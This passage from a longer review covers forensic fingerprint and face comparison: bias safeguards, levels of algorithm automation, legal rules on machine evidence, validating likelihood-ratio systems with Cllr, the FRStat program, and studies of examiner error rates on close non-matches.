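Courts face the same problem when the defence asks to see a program's source code. Swofford and Champod describe a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried, under which the defence would first have to show that the case falls outside the range of the validation studies, or at its edge, in a way that could plausibly affect the result. The manufacturer would then have to either let the defence test the program under the missing condition or hand over the code. For the print with seven minutiae, the test would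 probably be more useful, because reading the code would not show how often strangers' prints score high.

### Linear sequential unmasking

The examiner should record what is visible in the latent print before seeing any candidate. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for DNA in 2008, and in 2015 Itiel Dror and colleagues extended it to other comparisons as linear sequential unmasking. The examiner writes down the features of the item from the scene, and how confident each judgement is, before seeing the exemplar. The examiner may later revise this analysis, but only within limits and while documenting any changes.

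Examiners should mark the minutiae in the latent print before they compare it with the exemplar, so that the exemplar doesn't influence how they read the latent. The analysis step of ACE-V has the same purpose. Examiners should still be allowed to revise their markings later, because a clear exemplar can draw attention to a real detail they had overlooked. If the notes show nine minutiae marked before the comparison and four added afterwards, another expert can see that the four deserve less weight.

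In England and Wales, the Regulator's draft would have required laboratories to have safeguards against bias but let them choose which ones, such as blind examination or training. The Regulator's 2026 guidance advises against showing experts information irrelevant to their task, such as a suspect's previous convictions.

In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed an expanded version of the method, which orders all information by its relevance, its objectivity and how strongly it could bias the examiner. A match score rates well on relevance and objectivity, but a high score could also strongly bias the examiner. One solution is to show the examiner the score only after the comparison.

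### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

Dror and other researchers have proposed that fingerprint search systems remove the scores and ranks from the candidate list and present the records in random order. The examiner would compare each one and record a decision, and the laboratory could reveal the scores afterwards. Experiments that altered the order of the list prompted the idea, and a later section describes them.

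Shuffling the candidate list makes the search longer if the examiner stops at the first match. Suppose the true source is at rank 1 on a list of 20. In the original order, the examiner finds it on the first comparison. In a shuffled list, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the search takes 10.5 comparisons on average. If the laboratory already requires examiners to compare every candidate, shuffling adds no comparisons.

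Withholding the score from the examiner also has a drawback, because a score of 93 may be real evidence that the examiner then cannot use. But another person can combine the score with the examiner's opinion later. This is easier to do correctly if the examiner never saw the score, although the score and the opinion are still not independent. The examiner also still knows that every record on the list is there because the program found it similar.

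The proposal to hide scores and shuffle candidate lists is, for now, advice from researchers. The Regulator's draft included neither step in its nine AFIS duties, and OSAC leaves the display of scores to each laboratory.

### Disagreement and verification

If the program ranks someone first and the examiner excludes that person, fingerprint procedure requires nothing unusual, because the lead has failed. A disagreement is harder to resolve when the examiner identifies someone to whom the program gave a low score. The examiner could be wrong, or the program may have misread a distorted print.

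Most written rules on disagreement cover disputes between people. If two examiners disagreed, the Regulator's draft would have required a full record of what each saw and concluded, and of how they reached an agreed outcome. It also distinguished a difference of opinion from an error, and would have required the expert to declare any documented difference in the report. It cited a 2011 English appeal judgment, *R v Smith*, on the need to present such disputes so that a jury can resolve them. The draft did not require experts to declare a difference between an examiner and a program. The court rules may require this, since a low score from a validated program is arguably something that might undermine the opinion.

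A second examiner then verifies the result. The Regulator's draft let laboratories choose between open and blind verification, but required them to define when they used each and to include some blind checks of critical findings. The Regulator now advises that a review tests consistency better if the reviewer does not know the first opinion. Neither document covers a reviewer who does not know the first opinion but can see the score. If both examiners know that the candidate came first with 4,100 points, that number may have influenced both of them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

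### Wording the conclusion

Under ISO 21043-4, an examiner can express an opinion in several forms, including a likelihood ratio (LR) and a categorical opinion, such as a statement that a particular finger left the print. The standard allows a categorical opinion only if the examiner judges that it "would be impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true" (quoted in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026). This judgment sets the denominator of the LR, the probability of the observations under the alternative, to zero, so the ratio is infinite and the prior odds no longer matter.

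Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept that this is the logically correct condition for certainty, but argue that no expert can know that it holds. If the marks on a bullet correspond to those on test shots from a suspect's gun, the examiner must still rule out every other gun in the world before attributing the bullet to that gun. In practice, the examiner considers a few alternatives and ignores the rest without saying so. They argue that the judge or jury should decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to disregard.

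Testing cannot prove that examiners never make false identifications. If they made none in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That result would support a likelihood ratio (LR) in the thousands, but not an infinite one.

A defender of the clause could point out that the standard treats a categorical conclusion as an opinion rather than a fact, and that its own example of one rules out a source. Ruling out a source can be much easier than naming one, as when two clear prints have plainly different patterns. Kotsoglou and Biedermann reply that the text still allows experts to name a source, and they doubt that many people in a courtroom will feel able to challenge the word "impossible".

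The Regulator's guidance for England and Wales is narrower, giving only two uses for categorical opinions. An expert can exclude a source, or classify a material when no plausible alternative remains. Naming one finger as the source of a latent print does not fit easily into either use. Yet the 2024 draft for fingerprints allowed "identified" as an outcome if the examiner presented it as an opinion. The Regulator has promised further guidance for each discipline, which may settle the question.

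Where there are enough data, the Regulator prefers a calculated LR, and the form of the number should reflect the quality of the data behind it:

- **Good data:** two significant figures for an LR of 10 or more, and one below that. A calculated value of 2,137 becomes 2,100.
- **Limited data that another expert can inspect:** an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", with a verbal equivalent.
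- **Experience alone:** words only, with a statement that other experts might differ.

European guidance is less flexible. *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA that may have been transferred, reports that the European network of forensic institutes requires a numerical likelihood ratio (LR) and advises against making an assessment when nobody can assign one.

The Regulator also offers a standard warning against the prosecutor's fallacy. The expert must say how much other experts' opinions might vary. The Regulator expects little variation when a clean print is used to confirm someone's identity, and more for a complex mark from a crime scene.

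### Six levels of automation

These steps assume that a person forms the opinion. Swofford and Champod describe a scale of automation, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, that starts with experts working without an algorithm and ends with full automation. A method's level on the scale depends on when the program runs, how much the conclusion relies on it, and who decides when its result conflicts with the expert's view. The examples in the table are only illustrative.

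| Level | When the program runs | Main basis of the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Only to search | Expert | An examiner finds a candidate through AFIS and identifies the print from the ridges |
| 1. Assistance | After the opinion, if the expert wishes | Expert | An examiner unsure about a smudge runs a comparison program, gets a low result and consults a colleague |
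| 2. Quality control | After the opinion, always | Expert, with the program's support | A laboratory reports an identification only if the program's output passes a set minimum |
| 3. Informed evaluation | Before the opinion | Program, with the expert's support | An examiner reads the program's output and then weighs it with the ridges |
| 4. Dominated evaluation | In place of the expert's evaluation | Program | An analyst checks that a DNA mixture suits STRmix, runs it and reports the LR |
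| 5. Algorithm only | Automatically | Program | A system confirms that two clean sets of police prints match, and nobody reviews the result |

The main divide is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the expert reaches an opinion before seeing the program's evaluation. From level 3 upward, the program's evaluation comes first and is the main basis for the conclusion. The expert settles any conflict at level 1, while the laboratory's written procedures determine the outcome at levels 2 to 4.

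The divide matters in court because if a judge excludes a level 2 program, the expert can still testify, having formed an opinion first. At level 4 the expert has no separate opinion to offer. Swofford and Champod therefore expect fewer legal challenges at the lower levels. For fingerprints, they recommend aiming for level 2 or 3 after a short trial at level 1. They think level 4 is technically possible, but existing programs do not capture everything an examiner can see. They would use level 5 only for clean prints.

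The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less sharp than it looks in the table. At both levels, the laboratory reports a conclusion only if the expert and the program agree. Swofford and Champod classify level 3 as based mainly on the program, but they also describe the program's output at that level as one factor among many in the expert's opinion.

Level 0 can also involve an algorithm, despite its name. An examiner who sees a search score before comparing the prints has seen an algorithm's result first, as at level 3, even though the laboratory treats the score only as a lead. A laboratory that wants the benefits of level 2 would also have to hide the search scores from its examiners.

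### Who has the last word

Most fingerprint laboratories leave the final decision to the examiner. The usual argument is that a trained person can consider pressure, movement and fine ridge detail that a program leaves out, and can answer questions in court. Chris Lennard, an Australian forensic scientist, argued in 2013 that the examiner's opinion should be the evidence even when a statistical model informs it, and that the model's number should be presented in court only if necessary.

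Morrison and Stoel (2014), in *Forensic strength of evidence statements should preferably be likelihood ratios*, reply that this procedure gives up the model's main advantages. An LR calculated from relevant data is open to inspection, easier to test and less exposed to bias. If an expert is told that the LR is 2,000 and then settles on "moderate support", nobody can see how the expert got from one to the other, and the model's validation results no longer apply to the conclusion the court hears.

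On this view, experts should use their judgement at the start, when they choose the hypotheses and the data and check that the conditions fit. They then report the result without adjusting it. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how a laboratory can work this way and still conform to the ISO standard.

The difficulty arises when the expert knows something that the model does not take into account. In the earlier example, an examiner who recognises that the arrangement of ridges is common has good reason to think an LR of 2,000 is too high. Morrison and Stoel's view implies that the examiner should improve the model or withhold the number, because an adjustment based on judgement would be untested and might be too large or too small. This is sound advice for a laboratory planning its methods, but it is less useful to an examiner with a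 trial next month.

Swofford and Champod's level 2 is a compromise in which the examiner decides and the program then checks whether the evidence meets a set standard. They think examiners will accept this more readily than being replaced, because research in other fields suggests that people trust an algorithm more when they keep some influence over the outcome. Level 2 also addresses a weakness of level 1, where an examiner can dismiss an inconvenient result.

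The check gives less protection when the program and the examiner make the same mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the examiner wrongly identifies 0.8% of nonmated pairs and the program passes 10% of nonmated pairs. If their errors were independent, only 0.08% of nonmated pairs would get past both. But if the program passes 60% of the nonmated pairs that the examiner wrongly identifies, the figure is 0.48%. After a database search, the overlap in their errors could be large, because the search has already selected pairs that a program scores as similar. The check also blocks some correct identifications. If the examiner identifies 80% of mated pairs and the program passes 90% of those, the laboratory reports identifications for 72% of mated pairs.

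The three positions lead to different reports on the same print. Suppose an examiner is ready to declare an identification and a validated program gives an LR of 3. A laboratory that leaves the decision to the examiner reports an identification. One that follows Morrison and Stoel reports an LR of 3, which is weak support. A level 2 laboratory whose minimum LR is above 3 holds back the identification until it has completed its procedure for conflicts. ISO 21043-4 does not determine which position to follow, because ISO provides for opinions from human judgement as well as from statistical models.

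### What the law requires

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, and reflects a reliable method that the expert has applied reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would extend this test to machine output offered "without an expert witness", according to the text that Law360 published, but would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments. Rule 707 would change little for a fingerprint examiner who testifies, since Rule 702 already covers that testimony. It could matter if a prosecutor tried to introduce the result of a face search without an expert to explain it.

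Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), an analysis for the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Justice Department also thought Rule 702 was sufficient. In June 2026, the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. The evidence committee planned a small conference on it for the fall.

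Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This clearly includes a face search on a still from a security camera, but it is less clear whether it includes a search on a latent fingerprint.

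The two-person check has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A separate provision on searches of recorded material has no such exception. Under that provision, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. The Act does not require the two people to work without seeing the score, so two operators could satisfy it by looking in turn at the same highly ranked face.

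Under the Act as adopted, these duties applied from 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

The British government announced its plans on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies* (2026), a response to a public consultation. It intends to legislate for how police and other public bodies use these technologies, with specific powers and obligations for users. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers, and could monitor compliance and enforce standards. These proposals place no new duty on the operator who checks a face match today.

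## Validation tests of systems that turn scores into evidence

A laboratory that reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 2,000 should be able to show that its LRs of that size are about right. To do this, it runs a validation test, in which it uses the system on pairs whose true source it knows and checks the LRs against the truth. The test has to cover the calibration as well as the program.

### Building the test

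Pairs of prints whose source is known can come from volunteers or from closed cases. With volunteers, the laboratory can be certain who left each print, but the prints may be cleaner than those found at crime scenes. Prints from casework are realistic, but usually the only evidence of their source is an examiner's earlier identification. Good results on casework pairs therefore show that a program agrees with examiners, but not necessarily that its results are correct.

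Computer-generated faces avoid both problems. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) generated 4,991 fictional people and rendered each one as passport photos, everyday scenes, degraded security-camera stills and simulated video. The true source of every image is known, but the generator made some of these people look too alike, and their faces never age.

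The choice of nonmated pairs can make a test easy or hard. A face system will look excellent if most of its nonmated pairs consist of a young man and an old woman. Geradts therefore paired each synthetic person only with others of the same ancestry and gender, which is closer to the decision a court faces when the camera shows roughly what the offender looked like.

The images used in a validation test must also match the quality of those in the case. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) describes software that gives a pair of faces a score from 0 to 1 while a human expert examines the same images. It reports that poor images make it harder to convert the score into evidential value. One response is to include image quality in the calibration. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* (Macarulla Rodriguez,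 Geradts and Worring, 2022) found that this worked better than a naive calibration on three public collections of faces.

The pairs in the test must also be new to the system. A calibration model partly fits chance features of the pairs it learned from, so it will look better on those pairs than on new ones. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) carefully prevent this in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*. They collected two blog posts from each of 2,287 authors and divided the authors into five batches. In each round, they used two batches to train the system, one to adjust it, one to calibrate it and one to test it, then rotated the batches. Because they divided authors rather than posts, nobody's writing could appear in both the training and the test in the same round.

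The laboratory should set its pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise it can try several versions of the system, pick the one that happened to do best on the test pairs, and report that result as if it had tried only one version.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual pass mark is a limit on the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which condenses all the LRs in a test into one number. According to *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, researchers introduced it for systems that verify speakers, but it works for any method that produces LRs. The formula is:

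Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over nonmated pairs]

Each pair has a cost. For a mated pair the cost is small when the LR is large, and for a nonmated pair it is small when the LR is close to zero. Here is a toy test with three pairs of each kind:

| Pair | LR | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mated | 100 | 0.01 |
| Mated | 10 | 0.14 |
| Mated | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Nonmated | 0.01 | 0.01 |
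| Nonmated | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Nonmated | 2 | 1.58 |

The mean cost is 0.58 for both the mated and the nonmated pairs, so Cllr is also about 0.58. Nearly all of it comes from the two pairs whose LRs support the wrong hypothesis. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0. A system that always gave an LR of 1 would give the court no information, and its Cllr would be exactly 1 because every pair would have a cost of log₂ 2.

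The penalty for a misleading LR grows slowly with the size of the LR. For a nonmated pair, it is 1.58 if the LR is 2, about 10 if the LR is 1,000 and about 20 if the LR is a million. An infinite LR for such a pair gets an infinite penalty, so an expert who claims certainty and is wrong once has an infinite Cllr, however many other answers were right.

### Separating pairs and getting the size right

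Cllr adds together two kinds of error. A system may separate mated from nonmated pairs badly, or it may rank them well but give LRs of the wrong size. For example, squaring every LR in the table turns 100 into 10,000 and 2 into 4. The pairs stay in the same order, so the system separates them as well as before, but Cllr rises to 0.78. Squaring again raises it to 1.36, and the court would then do better to ignore the system.

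To tell the two faults apart, analysts calculate the lowest Cllr achievable by changing the sizes of the LRs without changing their order. In the toy test, this minimum is 0.33, reached when the two misleading pairs each get an LR of 1 and the other four get extreme LRs in the correct direction. The remaining 0.25 is calibration error. According to Vergeer, calibration error made up 70% of the older glass system's Cllr of 0.15. A laboratory can often reduce calibration error with better calibration data, but poor separation calls for a better program or better images.

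A Tippett plot shows the LRs themselves, with one curve for mated pairs and one for nonmated pairs. The horizontal axis is the LR, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the height of a curve at any point is the share of those pairs with an LR at least that large. In a good system, the nonmated curve drops at low LRs and the mated curve stays high until the LRs are large. At an LR of 1, the height of the nonmated curve is the share of nonmated pairs for which the evidence wrongly favours a common source. In the toy test, that share is one in three.

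The plot can also show whether large LRs are too large. If LRs of 100 or more are correct, they occur at least 100 times as often among mated pairs as among nonmated pairs. At most 100% of mated pairs can have such LRs, so at most 1% of nonmated pairs can. If the plot shows that 5% of nonmated pairs have LRs of 100 or more, the large LRs are too large, even if the curves for mated and nonmated pairs are far apart.

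*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024) uses Cllr and omits Tippett plots, because a plot for every combination of image quality and facial attribute would have been too many to compare. Cllr is a reasonable basis for choosing between systems, but a Tippett plot is more informative for a particular defendant, because Cllr is an average and can look good even when a few innocent people get very large LRs.

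### Results for finger marks, faces and voices

*Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* describes a test in which a new method had to match or beat a simple one that smoothed the score curves. On development data, the simple method had a Cllr of 0.16 for finger marks with eight minutiae, so the new method needed a Cllr of 0.16 or lower on the same data. The validators then measured both methods on eight-minutiae marks from real cases, which they had kept separate from the development data. The limit guards against adopting a method worse than the simple one, but it does not show whether 0.16 is good enough for a trial. The result applies only to marks with eight minutiae.

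Geradts tested a commercial system already in forensic use and seven open-source systems on 689,484 pairs of synthetic face images. The commercial system's results depended heavily on the images. The last column of the table gives the share of mated pairs that this system missed at a threshold that accepted one nonmated pair in 1,000.

| Images compared with a passport photo | Cllr | Mated pairs missed |
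|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, high quality | 0.115 | 13.2% |
| Security-camera stills | 0.127 | 17.1% |
| Video | 0.347 | 44.0% |

Geradts also tested the commercial system on real surveillance images of 130 people, mostly Croatian. Of the 198,237 pairs, 1,525 were mated. A calibration built on the synthetic stills gave a Cllr of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from a calibration built on the real images. With either calibration, about 0.5% of mated pairs and about 0.5% of nonmated pairs had misleading LRs. When the camera was 4.2 metres away, the Cllr was 0.075 with the synthetic calibration and 0.070 with the real one.

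These results depended on an extra step, which adjusts each score according to how strongly the questioned face resembles 600 unrelated synthetic faces. If it resembles many of them, its resemblance to the suspect counts for less, so the step accounts for some of the typicality that a similarity score leaves out. Without this step, Cllr was 0.13. With a variant that used only the 100 most similar synthetic faces, 4% to 7% of nonmated pairs had LRs above 1. Geradts chose the successful version after comparing several, and says that it needs to be confirmed on other real images.

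The people, images and processing all differed, so the values 0.020 and 0.127 do not show that real security cameras are easier than simulated ones. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* names such differences as the main obstacle to comparing systems and recommends public benchmark collections.

One Cllr for all pairs can also hide errors for particular groups. When Geradts used one calibration per system for everybody, the LRs for mated pairs of Indonesian faces were on average about twice as large as they should have been, relative to the average group, and those for Northern European faces were about 2.6 times too small. Real faces showed a bias in the same direction for Indian and white people, although its size varied with the collection. Such shifts barely change the overall Cllr. If a mated pair has an LR of 1,000 instead of 500, its penalty in the Cllr changes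 by less than 0.002, but the same shift doubles the odds against an innocent suspect. Separate calibrations for each group did not improve the overall Cllr, and the expert would first have to establish the suspect's ancestry to use them. Geradts prefers to report results for each group and image condition.

An easily overlooked setting, the minimum distance between the eyes, had a large effect on which images the test included. At the default setting, the commercial system failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from security cameras and video. After Geradts lowered the minimum, the system failed on only 3.3%. A laboratory that kept the default and dropped the failures would have removed many of its hardest images and overstated how well the system performed.

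Vergeer cites a published result for a system that represents each voice by the output of a neural network. Reshaping those outputs to fit the statistical model more closely lowered Cllr from 0.189 to 0.163 for male speakers in matched conditions, but Vergeer still considers the calibration poor. Matched conditions also make comparison easier. A threatening call from a mobile phone and a police interview in a quiet room differ in equipment, background noise and often the speaker's mood, so a laboratory could not assume a Cllr of 0.163 for that comparison without another test.

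### FRStat

FRStat, the fingerprint program that Neumann criticised, comes from the US Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory. Swofford, its main developer, describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination* (2022). Unusually, the laboratory used FRStat in casework and reported its numbers to courts.

An examiner uses FRStat only after comparing two prints and coming to believe that they share a source. The examiner marks between 5 and 15 corresponding features on both images, and the program measures how well their positions and angles agree. Because nobody marks features in exactly the right place, the program repeats the measurement 100 times with small random changes and keeps a conservative value from the low end of the results.

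It then compares that similarity value with two fixed curves for the same number of features. For the mated curves, 50 people each pressed a right thumb on a scanner eleven times, once normally and ten times while pushing or twisting until the skin began to slip. This gave 499 usable pairs. Examiners marked 15 features on each, and the developers drew random subsets of those features to get 1,996 values for each number of features from 5 to 14. According to Neumann, the nonmated curves are based on 2,000 values from about 100 pairs.

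FRStat reports the tails of the two curves and their ratio. The invented score of 93 had an LR of 2,000. If 60% of mated pairs score 93 or less and 0.02% of nonmated pairs score 93 or more, FRStat's ratio for the same score is 3,000. Neumann explains the ratio as a comparison of two risks, in which excluding the pair would on average be 3,000 times as risky as identifying it. Both risks are averages for prints with that number of features, not specific to the prints in the case.

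The 2,000 nonmated values, from about 100 pairs, are too few to observe a share of 1 in 10,000, so the program estimates the rarest values by extending the fitted curves beyond the data. The developers chose heavy-tailed curves to make these estimates more cautious. Geradts was stricter with faces and capped the LRs at what the data could support.

For the validation, the developers assembled five collections of prints:

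| Collection | Size | How the source was known |
|---|---|---|
| Prints that volunteers left on various surfaces | 288 mated pairs from 78 people | The developers knew who left them |
| Old FBI cases, from a public collection | 184 mated pairs | Accepted as mated |
| The laboratory's own cases | 605 mated pairs | Examiners had reported an association |
| Arbitrary pairings around one region of the finger | 500 nonmated pairs for each number of features | The developers knew that the fingers differed |
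| Top candidates from a database search | About 100 nonmated pairs for each number of features, in each of two regions of the finger | The developers confirmed that the top candidate was wrong |

The tests measured how many mated pairs had ratios above 1, 10 and 100, and how many nonmated pairs had ratios below those limits. Swofford uses the term "consistency" rather than sensitivity for the two casework collections because nobody knows for certain that those pairs are mated. The laboratory's own cases are also biased, because they include only prints that examiners had found good enough to associate and leave out the difficult prints on which examiners had reached no conclusion.

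The database candidates are the most demanding part of the test because they are the close non-matches that an examiner meets in casework. The developers searched each print against about 100 million others from about 10 million people, and compared it with the wrong finger that the search system ranked first. The test includes few of these pairs. Even if FRStat gave none of 100 such pairs a ratio above the limit, the true rate of ratios above the limit could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

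In a related criticism, Neumann argues that the nonmated curves should have come from close non-matches. Neumann reads the developers' account as saying that they built the curves from random pairs and used close non-matches only in the test, but the developers wrote that they had deliberately biased the curves towards high similarity. Which pairs are appropriate depends on how the number is used. If an examiner presents it as the risk of a false identification after a database search, the curves should contain the kind of pair that such a search finds. If it were a true LR for a random stranger, random pairs would be appropriate, and the low prior odds would account for the search.

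FRStat's results also depend on the examiner, because the program measures only the features that the examiner marks. In the test with 500 nonmated pairs, examiners marked the features and the program matched them up to get the best possible fit. This made the test hard in one respect, because the program would find accidental resemblances. But in casework, an examiner who is already convinced may see a feature in a smudge because the exemplar has one there. The program will then accurately measure the agreement of a feature that may not exist. The developers' repeatability check did not cover this problem, because it ran 92 pairs 25 times each using the same marked features.

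In 2015 the laboratory announced that it would stop reporting identifications, exclusions and inconclusive results, and would instead state that prints from different sources were extremely unlikely to correspond so closely. From 2017 it also reported how many times more probable the correspondence was if the prints shared a source than if they did not. As Neumann points out, that wording describes a likelihood ratio (LR), so in the invented example the report would give 3,000 when the correct figure for the score was 2,000. Prosecutors have used FRStat results in US military courts, and by 2019 the results had also been offered in a civilian case in Texas, *Ex parte Areli Escobar*.

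### From the test data to the case

Someone has to decide whether the print or face in a case is enough like the test material for the test results to apply. FRStat's developers compared the clarity of latent prints using a rating program and found no significant difference between the volunteers' prints and the 184 from FBI cases. This is useful evidence, but failing to find a difference between samples of this size does not prove there is none, and prints of equal clarity can still differ in distortion.

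The examiner usually makes this judgement first, and it can be harder than it seems. For example, an examiner may sharpen a blurred face before running the comparison. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which a leading face-enhancement program raised the error rate of the face recognition that followed. A laboratory that validated its system on unenhanced stills therefore has no validation result for the sharpened one. After a software update, it also has no validation result for the new version. In Geradts's test, the most accurate system on security-camera stills, a recent design, had the largest differences between ancestry groups on video.

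The defence may disagree with the examiner about whether the test data fit the case, and the judge must then choose between two experts. A Cllr can't settle this dispute, because the defence is questioning whether the number is relevant. It helps if the validation report gives results for each condition separately, so that a lawyer whose client was filmed from four metres away can ask about the result at that distance instead of the average. Swofford also recommends that an independent authority regulate such algorithms and that examiners learn more about scientific interpretation.

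Validations of this kind also don't test the person who reads the output. The face tests measured the software's LRs and the FRStat tests measured its ratios, but neither measured whether an examiner would notice that an LR was implausible or give it too much weight. Geradts plans a study with examiners and has piloted 40 synthetic test items for it. Some of the generated images contained readable text or accessories that gave the answer away.

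## Tests of fingerprint examiners on pairs chosen by a search system

A database search tends to turn up close non-matches, so an examiner who rarely errs on ordinary pairs could still err often on pairs from a search. Researchers have studied this risk with black-box tests, deliberately deceptive pairs, and fake cases mixed into a laboratory's daily work.

### The 2011 study

The FBI and its research contractor Noblis ran the first large test after the FBI wrongly matched a latent print from the 2004 Madrid bombing and an internal review called for research. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each from a pool of 744 (520 mated and 224 nonmated). The nonmated pairs came from difficult comparisons found by searching the FBI's database, which then held the prints of 58 million people.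 Most examiners were volunteers, and the median experience was 10 years.

Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, a rate of 0.15% (rounded to 0.1% in the paper). Five examiners made these errors, and no two made an error on the same pair. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanized metal, and the process used to make them visible had often turned the ridges light instead of dark.

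Erroneous exclusions were much more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one, although 65% of participants said they were unaware of making any since training. Examiners treat a false identification as the worse mistake, and their thresholds reflect this. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a later test on palm prints that found the same imbalance, with 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% erroneous exclusions.

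No two examiners made the same false identification, so the researchers concluded that blind verification would probably have caught all six. It would also catch most erroneous exclusions, but these clustered on certain pairs. The researchers estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same mated pair 0.85% of the time, compared with about 0.56% (7.5% of 7.5%) if the errors had fallen at random. When Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested examiners (*Repeatability and Reproducibility*, 2012), the examiners repeated 30% of their own erroneous exclusions but none of the four false identifications that were retested.

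The 2011 study compared the answers of examiners who had worked alone, and none of them verified another's work. In many laboratories, the second examiner can see the first one's conclusion. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Kelley and Pan, 2019) found that verification did little to reduce errors in a declared proficiency test, one that examiners know they are taking.

### A larger database and closer nonmates

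The FBI has since replaced its search system with Next Generation Identification (NGI), which is larger and can return nonmated prints that look much more like the print being searched. Hicklin and colleagues repeated the test with pairs from NGI searches in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2022). They assigned each of 156 practising examiners 80 nonmated and 20 mated pairs. Most pairs in the 2011 pool were mated. The new mix is closer to that of a candidate list, where nearly everyone is the wrong person.

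To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the latent prints came from 150 fingers of 23 people. Examiners did not know what share of the pairs were mated, and they could not skip a pair or change the order. They gave 14,224 answers, 2,830 on mated pairs and 11,394 on nonmated ones.

| Answer | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
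| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false identifications) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (erroneous exclusions) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 2025 rates are shares of all answers, whereas the 2011 rates leave out latent prints that examiners judged to be of no value. Without the "no value" answers, the 2025 rate of false identifications is still about 0.2%, and the rate of erroneous exclusions rises to about 5%. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. They suggest that the precautions some agencies take with NGI searches may be working. But the two studies used different examiners and prints, so the comparison cannot show why the rate stayed low.

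One participant made most of the false identifications, wrongly identifying more than one in ten of their nonmated pairs. The overall rate of 0.2% corresponds to roughly 23 errors, so the other 155 examiners made at most about 11 between them, a rate of 0.1% or less. The average therefore overstates the risk from most examiners and greatly understates the risk from one, and a defendant cannot tell from it which kind of examiner handled the case.

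As in 2011, no two examiners made the same false identification. But other examiners reproduced 15% of the erroneous exclusions, so a second opinion is less likely to catch an erroneous exclusion than a false identification.

### Pairs chosen to deceive

*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reported error rates about a hundred times as high. Examiners at 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took a mandatory online test that included two close non-matches. In each, the examiner saw eight minutiae that agreed and then one that did not. False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) on one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the other. The combined rate was 21.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.2% to 28.0%.

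The written comments suggest how this happened. Many of the examiners who made a false identification noted no important difference between the prints. Fewer saw a difference but dismissed it as an unimportant artifact.

The choice of pairs accounts for much of the gap, because the 2025 study evidently included no pair as misleading as either of Koehler and Liu's two. About 75 people judged each nonmated pair in the 2025 study. A pair as deceptive as the easier of Koehler and Liu's would have fooled about 12 of them, but no pair fooled more than one.

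Nobody has established how common such pairs are, and they could be common enough to matter. The 2025 test had 151 nonmated pairs. Even if those were a fair sample of what searches return, finding none as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's would rule out only frequencies above about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 2% of nonmated pairs were that deceptive and examiners wrongly identified a fifth of them, the false identification rate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, twice the rate that Hicklin and colleagues measured.

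Earlier tests make it possible to separate the pairs from the people to some extent, because one of Koehler and Liu's pairs had been used before. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, collect the results:

| Who judged the reused pair | False identifications | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners in a 2013 study with US government funding | 11 of 124 | 8.9% |
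| Experienced examiners in a later study by Liu and colleagues | 3 of 29 | 10.3% |
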